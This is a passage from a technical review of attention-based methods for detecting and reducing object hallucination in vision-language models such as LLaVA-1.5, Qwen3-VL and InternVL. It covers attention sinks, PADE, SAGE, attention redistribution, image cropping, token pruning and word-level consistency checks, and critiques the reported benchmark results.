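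The same researchers replaced the photograph with a blank grey image and kept the original caption. A detector that relied on what the picture shows should then have done no better than guessing. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, detectors based on the model's confidence did fall to that level, but SVAR and PAS hardly changed, even though SVAR measures attention to image tokens. In a few of the other models, some detectors depended on both position and the picture, which may explain SVAR's lead in the newer models.

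### Does lateness cause hallucination by lowering attention?

Comparing words at the same position could hide a real effect. Late words may be hallucinated more often because the model attends less to the image by then. If so, position influences hallucination through attention, and holding position fixed would remove much of the effect the comparison is meant to detect.

Even among words at the same position, the amount of attention the image receives varies, because the photographs and sentences differ. If low attention causes hallucination, the words with less attention to the image should be hallucinated more often. Zohrabi and colleagues found no such pattern, at least in attention averaged over heads and layers.

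Another possible explanation is that captions usually begin with large, obvious objects and leave small or unclear ones for later. The later objects would be harder to recognise however the model divides its attention. Captions that start with the difficult objects could help distinguish the two explanations. If low attention causes hallucinations, this order should reduce them because attention to the image is still high at the start of the caption, and any remaining hallucinations should still have low attention. If difficulty is the cause, hallucinations should move to the start along with the difficult objects, and low attention should no longer identify them.

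*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* reports such a test, using a prompt that asked for the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see elements first and the most prominent objects afterwards. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the responses, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the ability of SVAR and PAS to detect them fell nearly to the level of guessing. The main comparison covered objects that the model mentioned under both this prompt and the ordinary one, so a change in which objects it named can't explain the drop.

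This favours difficulty over low attention as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of attention, because the new prompt also includes a request to name things the model can barely make out and may encourage guessing. The prompt also changed the order of objects more in some models than in others. Still, low attention to the image isn't a stable sign of hallucination, even within one model.

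### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

The comparisons so far measure how much attention the image receives as a whole, but a model could attend strongly to the wrong part of the image. Liu and colleagues examined where attention falls using VisualCoT's boxes around the evidence. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, the deeper layers gave the boxed evidence more attention than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong.

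Liu and colleagues call the second case "seeing but not believing". In their examples, one model declined to answer although the evidence was in the image, another gave only part of the answer, and a third added the phrase "nano receiver" to an answer about a Logitech product. All three had attended strongly to the correct region. Liu and colleagues think "nano receiver" came from text where the phrase often appears with the brand name.

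The averages show that attention often reaches the evidence before a wrong answer, but they don't show how often. Suppose that each evidence token gets ten times as much attention as an ordinary token for 60% of wrong answers, and the same amount as an ordinary one for the other 40%. The average is still 6.4 times as much. Misplaced attention could therefore be involved in a large minority of the errors even when the average is high. It would be more useful to count the wrong answers for which the most-attended token, after sinks are removed, is outside the box.

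"Seeing" may also be too strong a word. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks large photographs before encoding them. If the answer is printed in letters only a few pixels high, the right image token may encode only that some text is there, in which case more attention to that token can't recover the letters.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Language models may rely too heavily on familiar word patterns, or they may make poor use of the evidence they have, as text-only models sometimes do with a document that contains the answer. A third possibility is that the model cannot make out the relevant detail in the image. The attention map could look the same in all three cases, highlighting the right region even though the answer is wrong.

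### Which errors better-placed attention could prevent

A claim that better-placed attention prevents errors has to specify which kind. In the simplest case, the question is about something visible that the model's attention missed. If the relevant image tokens contain the answer, moving attention to them could correct the error. This may happen fairly often with small objects in crowded scenes, like the cups that the large bottle overshadowed in Lyu and colleagues' example.

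When the relevant patch is ambiguous, increasing attention to it could make hallucination more likely. Wang and colleagues removed many hallucinations by covering the patches where attention had concentrated. A method that instead strengthened attention to those patches might increase the model's confidence that the ceramic shape is a bowl. Positive attention dynamics (PAD) would not necessarily prevent this, since attention also rises in the later layers when the model names an object that isn't there.

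A model may also hallucinate an object because the text leads it to expect one. For example, it might mention a microwave in a kitchen that has only a toaster. Strengthening attention to the toaster may add the toaster to the caption without removing the microwave, because the toaster's patches don't show whether there is a microwave elsewhere in the image.

Even if strengthening attention to selected patches reduces hallucinations, that wouldn't prove that it mattered which patches were selected, because the method usually also increases the image's total share of attention and may change the length or order of the caption. A fair test would keep the total fixed and compare moving attention to the core region with moving the same amount to random patches, or to patches that stand out regardless of the question. It should also report hallucinations by position in the caption, so that shorter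 captions aren't mistaken for more accurate ones.

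## Whether strengthening attention to core regions reduces hallucination

Three recent methods change a vision-language model's attention while it generates text, without retraining it. Visual attention redistribution moves attention from sinks to other image tokens. PADE strengthens the tokens with high positive attention dynamics (PAD), and SAGE strengthens a region that a separate vision model selects. In tests by their developers, all three reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and several other models. It is much less certain that they do so by directing attention to the core region. Only SAGE's developers compared the chosen region with a random one. SAGE improved accuracy on POPE by less than half a point when the layer was fixed in advance.

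### How an added score changes attention

PADE and SAGE change the attention scores before softmax turns them into weights. Because softmax is exponential, adding $\delta$ to the score of token $i$ multiplies its odds against any unchanged token $j$ by $e^{\delta}$:

$$\frac{\alpha'_i}{\alpha'_j}=e^{\delta}\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

Suppose a token on the woman's phone receives 0.2% of a head's attention, and only its score changes:

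| Added score | Odds multiplied by | Phone token's new share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54% |
| 3 | 20 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 23% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 69% |

Adding 0.1 to a token's score barely changes its attention, while adding 7 gives it most of the head's attention. If a sink gets 100 times as much attention as the phone token, the phone token's score has to increase by about 4.6 to match it.

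### Visual attention redistribution

Kang and colleagues edit the weights after softmax. At each layer except the last, their method works as follows:

1. Mark every token whose sink-dimension value is at least 20 as a sink, whether it is an image token or a text token.
2. Set aside the heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention.
3. Among the remaining heads, keep those in which ordinary image tokens receive a large enough part of the image's attention. The minimum is 50% for hallucination tests, 80% for general questions and 90% for tests of fine visual detail.
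4. In these image-centred heads, take 60% of the attention on the sinks and divide it among the ordinary image tokens in proportion to the weights they already have.

With $S$ for the set of sinks and $N$ for the ordinary image tokens, the new weight of an ordinary image token is

$$\alpha'_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}+\Omega\,\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{m\in N}\alpha_{im}},\qquad \Omega=0.6\sum_{m\in S}\alpha_{im}$$

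For example, a head might give 50% of its attention to the text sink, 10% to visual attention sinks, 20% to ordinary image tokens and 20% to other text. It would pass both tests for an image-centred head. The method moves 36 percentage points of attention to the ordinary image tokens, raising their share from 20% to 56%. The weight of each of these tokens grows by a factor of 2.8, so a token on the phone goes from 0.2% to 0.56%.

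In this example, five sixths of the freed attention comes from the text sink, so the method mostly shifts attention from text to image. It also leaves the ranking among ordinary image tokens unchanged, so it amplifies the tokens that already had high static attention rather than picking out a core region.

The choice of heads is essential. When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks tested. This is probably because many heads attend to the text sink, which lets them contribute almost nothing. Moving 60% of that attention to image tokens, whose value vectors are of ordinary length, would make those heads add image content to every text token.

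The effect also depends on where the freed attention goes. On POPE, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.9% when it went to image tokens and to 85.3% when it went to image and text tokens together. Accuracy fell to 70.0% when all the freed attention went to text tokens.

### PADE

For each word the model writes, PADE computes the PAD map and uses it to change the scores in a single layer, by default the last. Lyu and colleagues first adapt the map to each head. Heads differ in how widely their scores spread, so the same added score could be large in one head and negligible in another. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of the head's image scores, which is the median distance from the median:

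$$s'_{hj}=s_{hj}+\lambda\,\text{MAD}_h\,\tilde P(j),\qquad \text{MAD}_h=\operatorname*{median}_j\Big|\,s_{hj}-\operatorname*{median}_m s_{hm}\Big|$$

Here $s_{hj}$ is the score of image token $j$ in head $h$, $\tilde P$ is a version of the PAD map and $\lambda$ sets the strength, normally 0.1. Medians keep sinks from inflating the result. The scores in the four-token example are 5, 2, 1 and 1, so the median is 1.5 and the MAD is 0.5. If the sink's score were 50 instead of 5, the MAD would still be 0.5, but the standard deviation would rise from 1.6 to 21.

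Lyu and colleagues don't define how $\tilde P$ differs from the original map, so the size of the added score is unknown. If they rescale the map so that its highest value is 1, the top token in a head with a MAD of 1 gets an added score of 0.1, and its odds rise by 11%. If they don't rescale it and its highest value is 0.02, the odds rise by only 0.2%. They say that raw PAD values are several orders of magnitude smaller than attention scores, so some rescaling seems likely. But even an added score of 0.1 would leave the big sinks with far more attention than the core region. If a sink has the highest PAD, it also gets the largest added score.

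Raising the image's scores takes attention away from the question and from the words already written. To offset this, PADE subtracts the average added score from the score of every token in the system instruction, a step called system-token compensation. In LLaVA-1.5, these tokens include the text sink at the start of the prompt, so PADE also takes attention from it, though probably much less than redistribution does.

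Lyu and colleagues tried PADE in different layers of LLaVA-1.5 and found that it generally worked better in later ones and best in the last. They say attention has drifted away from the core regions by then, so re-emphasising them helps most there. The last layer is the only one that Kang and colleagues leave untouched, because they think it has a specialised role.

The last layer is also the safest place to intervene, because no later layer uses its output and a change there affects only the prediction of the next word. A change in an earlier layer would alter hidden states used in later layers and in predicting later words. The drawback is that PADE can only make the next word depend a little more on what the image tokens already contain, and can't help the model infer anything more from the image.

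### SAGE

Song and Yoo choose the region before the model starts to answer. A separate vision encoder scores every patch, and the highest-scoring patches form a mask. Of the three encoders they use, only CLIP uses the question to score patches, while ViT and DINOv3 give high scores to whatever stands out in the image.

At one chosen layer, SAGE adds 5 to the attention scores of the image tokens inside the mask and subtracts 2 from those of all other image tokens. It does this in every head and keeps the same mask for the whole answer. The ratio of attention on a token inside the mask to attention on one outside therefore grows by a factor of $e^{7}$, or about 1,097.

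Suppose a head gives 85% of its attention to text, 1% to the image tokens inside the mask and 14% to the rest of the image. SAGE changes these shares to 36% for the text, 63% for the mask and 0.8% for the rest of the image. This redirects attention within the image, but it also raises the image's total from 15% to 64%, so an improvement could come from either effect.

The effect on accuracy depends on how strongly attention is adjusted. Song and Yoo tried six settings on MMVP, a test that uses pairs of similar images. The default raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.0%, but four of the six settings lowered it. Adding 9 inside the mask and subtracting 4 outside it reduced accuracy to 55.9%, and subtracting 2 outside without adding anything inside reduced it to 54.1%.

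### Fewer hallucinations on CHAIR and POPE

Lyu and colleagues compared PADE with redistribution on five models. The table gives the sentence-level CHAIR scores, in percent:

| Model | Unmodified | Redistribution | PADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.4 | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.4 | 52.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 52.1 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.2 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

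On POPE's adversarial questions, PADE raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 75.87% to 78.47%, compared with 77.43% for redistribution.

PADE's improvement over the unmodified models is fairly convincing, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, where it is about six points, but its lead over redistribution is not. CHAIR is usually measured on 500 captions, so one point is five captions, and chance can easily move a rate near 50% by two points. Lyu and colleagues let the models pick words partly at random but don't report how much the results vary between runs. Their figures for PADE also disagree with each other by about as much as its lead over redistribution. The main results give 47.3 for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 47.8 for Qwen-VL, but the ablations, in which they remove one component at a time, give 47.9 and 47.3.

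PADE does better than redistribution in all five models and on all three types of POPE question. However, Lyu and colleagues chose the layer and strength by their effect on CHAIR in LLaVA-1.5, which probably makes PADE look better than it is on that test.

PADE seems to reduce hallucination without making captions less informative. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, PADE lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 36.4% to 31.4%, while the share of annotated objects the descriptions mentioned rose slightly, from 51.0% to 51.8%. Two of the competing methods, OPERA and PAI, also reduced hallucination, but their descriptions mentioned fewer of the objects.

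Results for the same method vary a good deal between papers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a separate group from the one that developed the key edit, also tested redistribution on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *TokenPenalty*.

| Source | Captions with a hallucination: unmodified | With redistribution | Hallucinated share of objects: unmodified | With redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 45.0% | 43.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
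| Lyu and colleagues | 55.1% | 49.6% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 51.0% | 52.4% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

The unmodified model's score differs by ten points between papers, so the test conditions must differ too. PADE's score of 48.6% is worse than the 45.0% that Kang and colleagues report for the unmodified model.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude from the increase in the last row that redistribution damages long descriptions, but their other figures suggest a milder interpretation. Redistribution lowered the share of objects that were hallucinated, and the captions mentioned 79.1% of the objects in the photographs, up from 75.2%. A caption that names more objects has more opportunities to get at least one wrong. The 1.4-point increase could also be due to chance.

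PADE is not clearly better than redistribution outside hallucination tests either. In both papers, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 50.0% on VizWiz, which consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Kang and colleagues report 53.7% with redistribution, and Lyu and colleagues report 52.1% with PADE. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions, the score rises from 31.1 to 33.7 with redistribution and from 31.1 to 32.4 with PADE.

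### Does it matter which region gets the attention?

PADE is named for the PAD map and justified by it, but Lyu and colleagues never test the map itself. Their February preprint reports two ablations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the MAD scaling raises the CHAIR score from 48.6 to 54.9, and removing the system-token compensation raises it to 49.2. The score of 54.9 is close to the unmodified model's 55.1, which shows that the added scores must be large enough to have an effect. Neither ablation shows that the added scores must go to the tokens with high PAD.

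One could test that by keeping the layer and strength fixed and replacing the PAD map with static attention, a uniform map that gives every image token the same value, or a map with the PAD values shuffled among the tokens. If the uniform map also lowered the score to about 49, the benefit would come from more attention to the image as a whole.

Redistribution is a rough substitute for this comparison because it uses static attention with the sinks removed. It gains 5.5 points, compared with PADE's 6.5. The two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the remaining point to PAD, but most of the improvement evidently doesn't require PAD.

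A method can also reduce hallucination without selecting a region. PAI strengthens attention to the image in all heads and also compares the model's predictions under different visual conditions. When Zohrabi and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5 with random sampling, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 53.0% to 42.0%, a larger drop than PADE's. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, PAI lowered the share only from 55.1% to 53.1%. This gap suggests that a method's ranking depends heavily on who runs it and with which settings.

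SAGE provides better evidence, because Song and Yoo included a random control. They fixed the layer at 24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B before running the benchmarks, since attention there depended least on stable, sink-like patterns. They then repeated the test with a random set of image tokens of the same size:

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Layer 24, random tokens | Layer 24, selected tokens | Best layer for each score |
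|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 44.0 | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| GQA | 57.1 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| POPE, accuracy | 72.7 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| POPE, F1 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| MMVP, both images of a pair correct | 35.6 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 37.8 |

The choice of region clearly matters on TextVQA and GQA. Strengthening attention to the selected tokens raised accuracy by 10.6 points on TextVQA and 5.2 on GQA, while strengthening attention to random tokens didn't raise it at all. Fixing the layer in advance lowered accuracy by less than a point on either benchmark, so the choice of layer explains little of the gain.

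With the fixed layer, the gain on POPE, the only hallucination test in the table, fell from 0.9 to 0.4 points in accuracy and from 3.7 to 0.6 points in F1. Most of the apparent F1 gain therefore depended on choosing the best layer after seeing the results.

The unmodified scores are also surprisingly low. Kang and colleagues report 58.2% on TextVQA for the same model, which is higher than SAGE's best result here. Part of the large gain may come from compensating for a set-up in which the model does poorly. The random control is also imperfect because random tokens usually start with less attention than prominent ones, so the same added score moves less attention from the text to the image.

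If SAGE works by directing attention to the evidence for a particular question, masks that take the question into account should do better. On POPE, they did so in only two of four models. The last three columns give the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, at the best layer for each:

| Model | Unmodified accuracy | CLIP (uses the question) | ViT (ignores it) | DINOv3 (ignores it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
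| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.75% | 4.09 | 3.06 | 0.25 |
| NVILA-8B | 85.37% | 6.83 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.94% | 0.65 | 1.21 | 2.41 |
| InternVL3-2B | 87.97% | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

In Qwen2-VL and InternVL3, both masks that ignore the question beat CLIP. The gap is wider on TextVQA, where InternVL3-2B gained 12.6 points with CLIP and 25.9 with DINOv3. These results show that strengthening attention to whatever stands out in a picture provides much of the benefit. They don't prove that the question is irrelevant, because CLIP may be worse at outlining the relevant patches.

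Another problem with POPE is that some questions ask about absent objects, which no mask can locate. SAGE still selects the highest-scoring patches and strengthens attention to them. With CLIP, these are the patches that most resemble the absent object, which might encourage the model to answer "yes".

### Newer models

PADE's five test models date from 2023 and 2024. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that redistribution, at least, helps less in stronger models. Redistribution lowered the share of captions with a hallucination by 1.8 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3.3 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but by only 0.4 points in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.6 in InternVL2-8B. With 500 captions, the last two reductions would be two and three captions.

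SAGE's gains also shrink under stricter conditions. Song and Yoo tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, InternVL3 and NVILA with one fixed layer per model family and a mask of 48 tokens. The gain was 1.6 points on TextVQA and 2.6 on GQA, compared with 10.6 and 5.2 for LLaVA-1.5-7B alone. Song and Yoo don't report POPE scores for this test.

Zhang and colleagues, the group behind the key edit, redistributed the attention on visual attention sinks at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They divided it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. One version did this in all heads and another only in heads that gave the image more than half of their attention. Attention on the object in question rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy on V\* stayed flat in both models with both versions.

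The extra attention changed some of the models' answers but didn't make them more accurate overall. The models gave the same answer as before on 89% to 97% of the questions. By comparison, after the key edit, Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 99% and InternVL3.5-8B on 94%. The KL divergence was 0.01 to 0.09, compared with at most 0.004 for these two models after the key edit.

This is evidence against the idea that more attention to the right object generally produces better answers, but it is a limited test of hallucination. The questions in V\* are about small details of objects that are in the picture, so they don't test whether a model would invent an object. The objects also start with very little attention. If a target receives 0.2% of a head's attention, multiplying that by 2.6 raises it to only 0.52%, whereas SAGE's added score of 5 could raise it to more than 20%.

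Zhang and colleagues' version also took the freed attention only from image tokens, while Kang and colleagues' original took it from the text sink as well. That probably explains why the newer models still worked when the researchers changed every head, whereas LLaVA-1.5 broke down completely. It also means that the test moved less attention to the image than the original method would have.

Newer models also have fewer hallucinations to correct. When the models always chose the most probable word, Zohrabi and colleagues found hallucinations in 24.8% of Qwen3-VL's captions and 31.6% of InternVL3.5's, compared with 51.6% of LLaVA-1.5's. Running PADE on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, with a random map as a control, would show whether its gains extend to newer models.

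### Costs to fluency

Zohrabi and colleagues report that changing a model's attention also often makes its writing less fluent, with repetition or unnatural sentences. They suggest that the changes push the model into internal states it never encountered in training. Their comparison includes PAI and five other interventions but not redistribution, PADE or SAGE, which may have the same problem.

Redistribution and SAGE can do severe damage when applied to the wrong heads or layers. Redistribution in all heads left LLaVA-1.5 unable to answer. Errors that begin in the first few layers pass through all the later ones. When Song and Yoo applied SAGE to layers 1, 2 and 3 together, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA fell to 1.1%, compared with about 62% for combinations of later layers.

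PADE is probably gentler, since the change it makes in the last layer seems small. With PADE, LLaVA-1.5's scores rose slightly on two tests with open-ended answers, from 64.8 to 65.9 on LLaVA-Bench and from 31.1 to 32.4 on MM-Vet. These tests mainly grade an answer's content, so they could miss mild repetition. CHAIR would miss it entirely, because a caption that mentions the woman and her phone five times contains no hallucinated object.

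Zohrabi and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the model's attention unchanged and applying their hallucination detector, HaloProbe, to the model's output. In one version, the model generates five continuations at a time and keeps the one the detector rates best. This lowered the share of captions containing a hallucination from 52.0% to 25.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 25.8% to 15.6% for Qwen3-VL and from 34.6% to 15.0% for InternVL3.5. The F1 score for mentioning the right objects rose slightly in all three. The method takes about five times as much computation, and the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of pictures, because the detector was trained on MSCOCO photographs and CHAIR labels like those in the test.

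## Using attention maps to crop images and check answers

Visual attention redistribution, PADE and SAGE all change the attention weights a model uses to write its answer. A program can also leave the weights unchanged and use the attention map to alter the model's input or check its output. For example, it might enlarge the part of a photograph that receives the most attention, discard image tokens that receive little, or flag words that the attended patches don't support.

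Sinks can make attention maps unreliable for cropping images and checking answers, even when they don't harm the model's answer. In most models with sinks, the attention on them barely affects the hidden state, but a program that reads the map uses only the attention weights. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest image token takes an average of 25% of the image's attention. If the tokens on a small phone in the image together take 10%, the program will pick the sink, even though the model may be using the information from the phone without difficulty.

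### Cropping when the model is uncertain

Zhang and colleagues use the map to show a model part of the image again while it reasons, which they call a re-look. It works as follows:

1. Run the image and question through the model once with the key edit, which removes the sinks' pull on attention. Average the question's attention to the image over two layers near the middle.
2. Find the window, a third as wide and a third as high as the image, that contains the most attention.
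3. Let the unedited model reason in text. After at least 32 tokens, wait for the first point where the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds 1 nat.
4. Cut the window out of the original image and insert it into the reasoning as a second image, followed by "Looking at this region again,". The model then continues.

Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats and an even choice among three has 1.10, so the model must be uncertain among at least three tokens to reach the threshold. The re-look happens at most once per question.

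For cropping, the attention map only has to locate the evidence roughly. An error of a few patches doesn't matter as long as the crop still contains it.

The re-look raised accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks, by 4.3 points on average over all 40. The gain averaged 5.0 points on V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench, which ask about small details, and 2.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers a wider range of tasks. On V\* and HR-Bench, the re-look corrected 1,997 answers but also made 1,181 correct answers wrong.

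To isolate the effect of the sinks, Zhang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the raw map in the seven models other than Gemma-4. (In Gemma-4, the re-look already uses raw maps, from layers with almost no sinks.) Over these 28 combinations, the cleaned map gained 4.1 points and the raw map 2.9. Averaging the four benchmarks for each model shows where the difference comes from:

| Model | Mean gain, raw map | Mean gain, cleaned map |
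|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The top three models, which have strong sinks, gain an average of 0.8 points with the raw map and 3.5 with the cleaned map. The other four gain an average of 4.5 points with either map. The position of the crop explains this well. On V\*, crops based on Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map missed the target in 78% of cases, compared with 10% for crops based on its cleaned map.

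One could also choose the window using a map of positive attention dynamics (PAD), which would not need a separate pass with edited keys. Nobody has reported testing this. In Qwen3-VL, attention rises steeply when sinks appear, which could easily put the window in the wrong place.

### How much comes from extra pixels

Because the crop comes from the original file, it can contain detail that the model lost when it shrank the image. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 12.8 megapixels in these tests. The median V\* image has 3.4 megapixels, so the crop usually adds no pixels. The median image in the 8K version of HR-Bench has 39 megapixels, and the model first receives about a third of them. The three Qwen3-VL models gained an average of 2.6 points on V\* and 4.2 on the 8K images.

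A gain of 2.6 points on V\* is only five questions, and none of the three gains there is statistically significant, so these results are weak evidence that more than half the gain is unrelated to resolution. Zhang and colleagues think showing the model the same pixels again adds a few points at most. InternVL3.5, which accepts only about 2.4 megapixels, gained about 7 points on V\* and HR-Bench. Extra detail therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement, at least in models that shrink images heavily. One could test this by reducing each crop to the resolution at which the model first received that region.

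A crop could help the model even if it adds no new pixels. Unlike the original image tokens, the crop's tokens come after the question and part of the reasoning, so the model can use both when it processes the same patches again.

The results provide little evidence about whether waiting for uncertainty helps. In six of the ten models, the entropy threshold triggered a re-look on more than 90% of the questions in every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the threshold with inserting the crop at a random step or on every question.

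### Highlighting the evidence

Liu and colleagues keep the whole image but darken the parts that receive little attention, a method they call visual evidence augmentation. This method adds no pixels, so extra detail can't explain an improvement.

They first use 100 questions with boxes around the evidence to find the 10% of layers whose attention best ranks the evidence patches. This has to happen only once per model. For a new question, they average the attention in those layers, replace isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours, and blur the map. They then change the colour values $I$ of each pixel:

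$$I'=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I$$

Here $e$ is the pixel's value on the map and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A pixel with $e=1$ is unchanged, and one with $e=0$ drops to half its brightness. The model then answers the question from the altered image.

This method is more sensitive to the map's values than cropping is, because every value affects the picture. Suppose a sink has the map's highest value, scaled to 1, and the phone has 5% of the sink's attention. The phone then has 52.5% of its original brightness and the background 50%, so the highlighting is almost invisible. The filter for isolated patches removes a lone sink but leaves two neighbouring sinks of similar strength, because neither is ten times as bright as all its neighbours.

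Liu and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of questions about text in photographs and documents. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points and by 5.7 on average. In an ablation, the score fell from 73.4% to 70.9% without the map's filter and to 68.3% without its blurring.

The gains are harder to interpret because some models used another model's attention map. Reading the attention in the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues used the map from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points, was in one of these models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The four Qwen and Gemma models used their own maps and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, so the method doesn't require another model's map.

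The prompt also changed to include an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. That instruction alone could produce more exact matches when the answer is printed in the image. A baseline prompt with an instruction to focus on the visual evidence changed scores by less than a point, but it didn't restrict the model to words from the picture. Running the new prompt on undarkened images would show how much the highlighting adds.

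### Discarding image tokens

Image tokens usually far outnumber the words in a question, and processing them takes most of the computation. Pruning methods discard most of these tokens, often using attention to decide which to keep. FastV ranks them by the attention they receive from text in an early layer of the language model. VisionZip ranks them inside the vision encoder by the attention they receive from an extra token that summarises the image.

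Pruning only needs a ranking of tokens, and mistakes in it matter only if they push a useful token below the cut-off. A sink at the top does harm by taking a place that a useful token could have had, and how much harm depends on how many places there are. In Zhang and colleagues' pruning test on Qwen3-VL-8B, sinks took up only about 0.5% of the places, so dropping them could hardly have changed the result.

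*SinkPruner*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind POPE), prunes much more heavily. It treats the 1% of image tokens with the largest norms as sinks. In LLaVA-1.5 that is six tokens, which would fill 9% of the places if the model kept 64 tokens and 19% if it kept 32. SinkPruner replaces the six with one token, their average. It then keeps the tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder, adds some that differ most from those already chosen, and prunes again inside the language model according to how much attention each remaining token gets from the text.

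The table shows how much of the unpruned model's average score each method preserved:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 64 tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 11% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 74.1% | 57.5% | 83.6% |
| VisionZip | 93.2% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| SinkPruner | 96.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

Some losses are larger than these averages. With 11% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 83.0% to 70.8% on TextVQA, where the answer may depend on a few small letters. Run time also falls by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens. Removing 90% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens shortened a run through POPE by a third, from about 19 to 13 minutes.

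Filtering out sinks explains only part of SinkPruner's advantage. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, the full method scored 61.6. Leaving the high-norm tokens among the candidates lowered the score to 59.9, and removing the whole first stage lowered it to 51.4, so most of that stage's benefit must come from how it selects ordinary tokens. Li and colleagues also added only their sink filter to VisionZip, which improved its results by 0.9% to 2.6%.

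The same ablation offers some evidence that encoder sinks contain useful information. Deleting the high-norm tokens gave 60.2, hardly better than the 59.9 from leaving them in. Most of the improvement came from replacing them with their average, which frees five places and keeps most of their content. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that encoder sinks contain a rough summary of the image. The differences are small, though, and Li and colleagues' main results give 62.8 for the full method on the same test.

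### Checking a word against the attended patches

The remaining methods act on what the model has already written. Wang and colleagues' consistency check flags an object word if none of the three image tokens it attends to most decodes to something similar. The check treats a word as an object word if the image receives more than 15% of its attention, averaged over layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

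The check had a precision of 79% and a recall of 80%, compared with 65% and 72% for the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR). The check relies on the very top of the ranking being right, and sinks do the most damage there. If three sinks outrank a real suitcase, the check could wrongly flag the suitcase. The results suggest that this usually doesn't happen, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the check with the sinks removed.

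When the check flags a word, they again cover its most-attended patches and have the model write a new caption. If the word still appears, they also mix the logit-lens scores of the most-attended image token into the scores for the next word, which makes words for what the patch shows more likely. This changes the model's word choice but not its attention. Together, the two steps lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucination from 49.8% to 26.8%. On AMBER, the share fell from 32.0% to 14.7%, and the descriptions still covered 51% of the annotated objects.

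Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, use changes between layers, as PAD does. But they measure how much the whole map changes, not which tokens gain:

$$K_l=\sum_j p_l(j)\log\frac{p_l(j)}{p_{l-1}(j)}$$

Here $p_l(j)$ is image token $j$'s share of the attention given to the image at layer $l$. A small trained classifier takes all these values (31 for LLaVA-1.5-7B), along with the word's probability before and after greying out the 30% of the image with the most attention. On MSCOCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, it separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUC of 87.4, compared with 80.9 for SVAR.

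Most of this comes from the changes between layers, which alone gave 85.7, compared with 72.8 for the probabilities alone. In principle, the greying test measures more directly whether the model used a region, but it added less than two points.

The classifier may partly be detecting where in a caption a word occurs, since hallucinated objects tend to come late and attention also changes along the caption. Wen and colleagues don't control for position. Their tests on questions about whether an object is present mostly avoid this problem, and there the classifier's advantage over the entropy of the model's own prediction is usually small. Its AUC was between 2.1 points lower and 2.9 points higher in five of six cases, and 9.1 points higher in the sixth, LLaVA-1.5-7B on Pascal-VOC.

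### Reranking and editing captions

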